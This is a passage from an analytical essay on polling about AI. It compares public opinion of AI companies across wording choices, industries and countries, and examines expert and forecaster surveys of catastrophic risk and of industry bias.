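Offering a middle option can substantially change poll results. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from February 27 to March 3, in which 34% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 57% thought the opposite. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) describes a May poll that asked 1,000 adults whether they agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and let them choose "neither agree nor disagree". In that poll, 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% chose the middle option. The share of optimists was about the same in both polls, but the share of pessimists was 20 points lower in Verasight's. Many of NBC's pessimists seem likely to have chosen a middle option if they had been offered one.

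Verasight's format has its own bias, because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. For example, when the Pew Research Center asked whether the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, 55% agreed, but only 33% chose military strength when Pew offered good diplomacy as an alternative. Verasight's finding that 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks may therefore be an overestimate.

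Polls can be more misleading when the sponsor has a cause to promote. For its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the American campaign group Demand Progress had a polling firm question 2,000 adults in September 2025. The firm asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples. Answering no is hard to justify, since almost any tool could be used dangerously, but only 63% said yes, while 17% said no and 20% were unsure. News organisations and universities have less reason to lead people towards an answer, though they have some interest in a striking headline.

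People choose milder words when they can pick from a list. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many descriptions as they liked. Of those surveyed, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These answers point to wariness rather than terror, but YouGov asked more than five months before Coxon resigned.

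### AI companies compared with other industries

An AI company can score badly in a poll because people distrust companies in general. Gallup found in 2025 that only about 15% of Americans had much confidence in big business, and about 10% in Congress. In its June survey, Verasight asked whether companies in each of eight industries do more good or more harm, so the results can be compared across industries.

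| Companies | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| Casinos | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 19% | 75% |

AI companies score close to oil companies and well ahead of social media. AI looks like an ordinary, slightly unpopular industry here, whereas Quinnipiac's 74% on its own suggests a uniquely hated one. But the two questions measure different things. A company can do a lot of good under leaders the public distrusts, and people may like what AI does for them while disliking the people who sell it. Wilkins notes that in the CNBC poll, even data centres seemed less unpopular among young adults than the billionaires who pay for them.

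Distrust has not stopped people from using AI. In the same Verasight survey, 56% used an AI tool at least once a week, although only 45% trusted these tools to give accurate information. Young adults used AI most and had the lowest opinion of the companies. Of those under 30, 65% used it weekly, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over, but 21% said AI companies did more good than harm, compared with 32% of the older group. In Klein and Leffler's model, reputation keeps companies honest because customers leave a company they no longer trust. If people go on using chatbots from companies whose executives they don't trust, the penalty for being caught hiding something may be small, at least among ordinary users.

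Public distrust doesn't show that AI companies have hidden anything, because people can't see internal test results and may distrust even a candid industry. People can also fail to notice when an industry is deceiving them, as many did with tobacco. In 1954, when tobacco companies published their "Frank Statement" disputing the evidence against smoking, fewer than half of Americans told Gallup that smoking caused lung cancer. Three quarters of Americans now think tobacco companies do more harm than good, but that view came after lawsuits and leaked files had exposed the deception.

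### Trends in repeated questions

Because wording matters so much, only questions repeated word for word can show whether opinion has changed. In one of the longest such series, from Pew, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and was still 50% in 2025. In August 2026, scepticism in a new Pew poll crossed a "symbolic threshold" for the first time, according to *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026). The poll came before the September resignations, so they can't have caused that result.

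In annual surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, by contrast, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Attitudes then cooled, most of all among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it (Gallup, 2026). "Businesses" here includes companies such as banks and supermarkets that use chatbots, so the surveys are only indirect evidence about AI developers.

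Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March 2026 whether AI was having a positive or a negative effect on society. In September 39% said negative, a record, compared with 36% in August. With a margin of error of about 3 points in each poll, the margin on the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so the rise could easily be chance. Only 11% said positive, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. On whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, Quinnipiac found almost no change between March and September, despite the hacking incidents and resignations in between.

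Opinion has changed most clearly on jobs. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked the same question both times. The rise is much too large to be due to chance. It happened while Amodei was warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so his warnings may have contributed. If they did, his softer message of August 2026 would have to change many people's minds to undo their effect.

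Americans already preferred academics to technology companies as developers of AI in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT and before Anthropic existed. In June of that year Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of what is now the research organisation GovAI, had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults, and they published the results in January 2019. The questions are not comparable with those in the recent surveys. About half of Americans had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop AI for the public good. Facebook came last, with more than four in ten expressing no confidence in it. About 12% thought that highly advanced AI would be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction.

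### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in Italy and slightly more than in Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). High concern is therefore not limited to English-speaking countries. The share was 34% in the median country and only 16% in South Korea, which is rich and uses a lot of technology, so wealth alone does not make people anxious about AI.

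Other international surveys do show a broad divide between richer and poorer countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, draws its chapter on public opinion from several of them, covering more than 30 countries. One, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, questioned about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 39% of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. In another, the 2024 edition of Ipsos's annual poll, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with only 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

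The polling method may explain part of this gap. Ipsos polls people online, and it warns that its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and well-off than the population. People in some countries are also more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. These problems probably don't explain all of a difference of more than 40 points.

Few international polls ask about the companies that make AI. The public relations firm Edelman has done so for years, and in 2024 it reported that trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 61% to 53% worldwide and from 50% to 35% in the United States. Trust in technology companies in general was higher, at 76% worldwide. Edelman has technology companies as clients, so it might benefit from finding reputation problems to solve, but the fall in the United States fits what other pollsters have found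 since.

British opinion looks much like American opinion. About three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies, as Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, as they are in Verasight's American figures. Comparing Britain's three in five with the 37% of Americans who say AI companies do more harm than good shows very little about which country likes these companies less, because Verasight's question let people answer "about equal", which another 37% chose.

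## What AI experts think of the risks and of the companies

Researchers who publish on AI know more about the technology than most of the people who have to judge AI companies, and most of these researchers don't work for a frontier developer. If they thought the danger was negligible, the companies would have little to play down. Surveys suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously, although the results depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

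### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round. The researchers reached 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 each to take part, and 2,778 (15%) replied. To see whether wording mattered, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction.

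| What respondents estimated | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second question covers only one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median is twice as high. People may find a disaster more likely when a question describes how it would happen. It is also unclear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is some evidence the fraction is low.

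Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Self-selection can produce high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the audience's answers to a question adapted from the first one averaged 50.5%. AI researchers' answers averaged 16.2%, well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

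Grace tried to prevent this bias by telling invitees only that the survey concerned "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% had thought a great deal about the social impact of machines smarter than people. Among those who had thought about it only a little or very little, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence against the charge that campaigners produced the result, but it also makes the 5% less convincing as an expert judgement, since some respondents had hardly considered the question.

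People may also write 5% when they mean "unlikely". Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher figures. Her reply is plausible, but repeating the experiment on AI researchers would be a better test.

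AI researchers have a poor record of predicting when AI will reach milestones. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast was 2116, although the two questions mean almost the same thing. The respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of a mathematical conjecture that had been open since 1991.

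AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The latest detailed figures are therefore three years old and predate the hacking incidents and resignations of 2026.

### What researchers say worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe at all. It argues that such questions treat researchers' guesses as privileged knowledge, hide their uncertainty and leave no room for other worries. It also points out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts survey. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, has paid for a great deal of work on catastrophic risk. Grace answers that there is little reason to please a funder because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money went on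 paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

O'Donovan's team at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take part, unpaid, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

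The other 97% may still think extinction is possible. Someone who puts its chance at 5% can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it put alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Together, the four categories come to about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one. That is close to the share for malicious use, the largest category, but about nine in ten researchers still named something else.

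The two surveys conflict less than the researchers' argument suggests. In Grace's survey, 86% thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Yet most of the same population put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5% or more.

Grace also criticises the London survey's response rate, which she puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the survey, whereas they kept only completed responses with recorded consent. They accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

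### The MIT panel of risk specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and later compared their judgements with company documents. They invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20%) took part. The other panellists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. They answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and in the later rounds could revise their answers after seeing the group's ratings and anonymous reasons.

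For each risk they knew about, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. If organisations carried on as usual, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% from dangerous capabilities (such as deception and self-copying), 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% from misalignment. If governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 9%.

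These figures are higher than the 5% in Grace's survey, even though they cover a much shorter period, largely because the panel counted as catastrophic any loss above $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after finding that some harms already cost more than that every year. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not a forecast of mass death, since a wave of AI-assisted cybercrime could pass the new threshold without killing anyone.

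The panel's membership is a more serious problem. The panel attracted people who already worry about AI, and each member rated only risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both points. They reply that comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, though they accept that specialists' probabilities may be less accurate. The panel's ratings are therefore better evidence of how the risks compare than of how likely any of them is.

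### Professional forecasters

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, give much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, their median estimate of the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 was 0.38%. AI experts in the same tournament said 3%.

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics, and they have done badly on AI. When the Institute checked its tournament's early results, it found that they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts' forecast of 8.6% was also far too low. These results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, though underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't prove that either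 group underestimates that risk.

The Institute began a larger project with *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public every month. The wording of one early question misled the Institute itself. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario had come closest to the truth. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. These differ because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute corrected its wording after criticism, according to a comment on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”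 survey* also criticises the question for limiting respondents to three scenarios.

The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives new forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. People who expect such AI to be decades away can think it will be dangerous and still see little danger from next year's models.

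### Whether industry researchers give lower estimates

If commercial incentives bias people's judgement, researchers at AI companies should rate the risk lower than equally knowledgeable academics do. No published survey seems to have tested this properly, but several provide partial evidence.

AI Impacts found in its 2023 results that researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median risk of at least 5%. Industry researchers as a group therefore don't dismiss a danger that academics see, but the two medians could still differ, for example 5% and 10%. "Industry" also includes people at banks and chipmakers, who have much less at stake than someone with shares in Anthropic.

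Industry researchers were also less willing to take part. Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people who had and had not responded, and found that industry staff were only 61% as common among the respondents. This probably had little effect on the overall result. If 30% of the non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of the respondents did. Even if industry researchers' estimates were 5 points lower on average, that imbalance would raise the overall average by only

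(30% − 18%) × 5 = 0.6 points.

In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% at universities and research organisations) or jobs (9%, compared with 7%). Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% at universities. The results on public worry and environmental damage are what one would expect if people played down harms that their employers cause, but the result for jobs is the opposite. Researchers who fix unreliable products may also have good reason to think that outsiders overrate those products.

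The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel began with 339 experts, 76 of them from the AI industry. In its first results, the Institute found no systematic differences between the industry experts' forecasts and those of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists on the panel. But the questions were mostly about how fast AI would progress and spread, not how dangerous it would be.

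The MIT panel had nine members from frontier AI companies, too few for a useful comparison. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of nine people has a margin of error of about

1.96 × 20/√9 ≈ 13 points.

A proper test would put the same question about the same outcome to staff at frontier developers and to academics with similar specialities and experience. It would need to guarantee anonymity, because an employee may fear that a high figure will reach a manager or a journalist. With the same spread of answers, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap would take about

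2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20²/5² ≈ 250 people

in each group. That is feasible, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed the July letter about slowing automated AI development.

Even if company staff put the risk at 5% and academics put it at 10%, that would not show that money caused the gap. The less worried researchers may have been the ones who took the company jobs. Staff may also know something reassuring, for instance that a safeguard works better than outsiders think. Inside knowledge could equally raise their estimates, because they see unreleased models and failed tests. Surveys of people joining and leaving the companies could test whether less worried researchers are more likely to work there. A company could test the effect of inside knowledge by giving some academics the same access as its staff and checking whether the academics' estimates move towards those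 of the staff.

Finding no gap would be just as hard to interpret. Amodei and Hubinger give higher figures than the typical researcher in Grace's survey, and they work at a company whose founders were worried from the start. At such a company, financial incentives could lower the estimates of people who began with unusually high ones, and the average might end up close to academics'.

### What experts think of the companies

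In 2019, well before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents had the most trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Facebook, which also came last among the American public.

In 2023 Axios published a survey of just over 200 computer science professors, run with Syracuse University and the polling firm Generation Lab. Asked who should regulate AI, 37% of the professors chose a new federal agency, the most popular answer, and hardly any chose the private sector. Only about one in five thought that AI would definitely stay under human control. Yet Grace and colleagues report that 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up.

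In 2024, the Pew Research Center measured trust in companies more directly by surveying 1,013 American AI experts, found through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences, and 5,410 American adults. Of the experts, 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public. Knowing more about AI therefore doesn't seem to make people trust the companies much more.

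Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This is the largest difference by affiliation in any of these surveys, and it concerns how the companies would behave, not the size of the risk. Company staff may be defending themselves and their colleagues, or they may have seen careful work that academics haven't.

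In the more recent London survey, most researchers thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting AI research priorities, and two thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and industry and academic researchers gave similar answers.

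The MIT panel assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues studied company documents and found that companies in the roles most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

As in the polls of the public, none of these questions shows whether respondents think the companies describe the risks accurately.

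### Where experts and the public differ

Experts and the public disagree much more about AI's benefits than about the need for rules. Pew's two surveys used many of the same questions.

| Answer in 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Highly concerned about AI causing job losses | 25% | 56% |
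| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Worried that government regulation will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |

O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their international sample of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. But both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms.

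Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also see a substantial risk of catastrophe. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) held both views.

Researchers more often hold such mixed views than the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which classed 41% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Surveys that only measure whether someone is optimistic or worried will miss these mixed views. The 68% and the 5% come from the same survey, but a company can quote the first to reassure people and a campaigner can quote the second to alarm them.

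Anthropic compared its staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 39% of American adults did. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so ignorance of current models doesn't explain the gap. The staff see research that the public doesn't, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join Anthropic, and its shares are worth more if progress is rapid.
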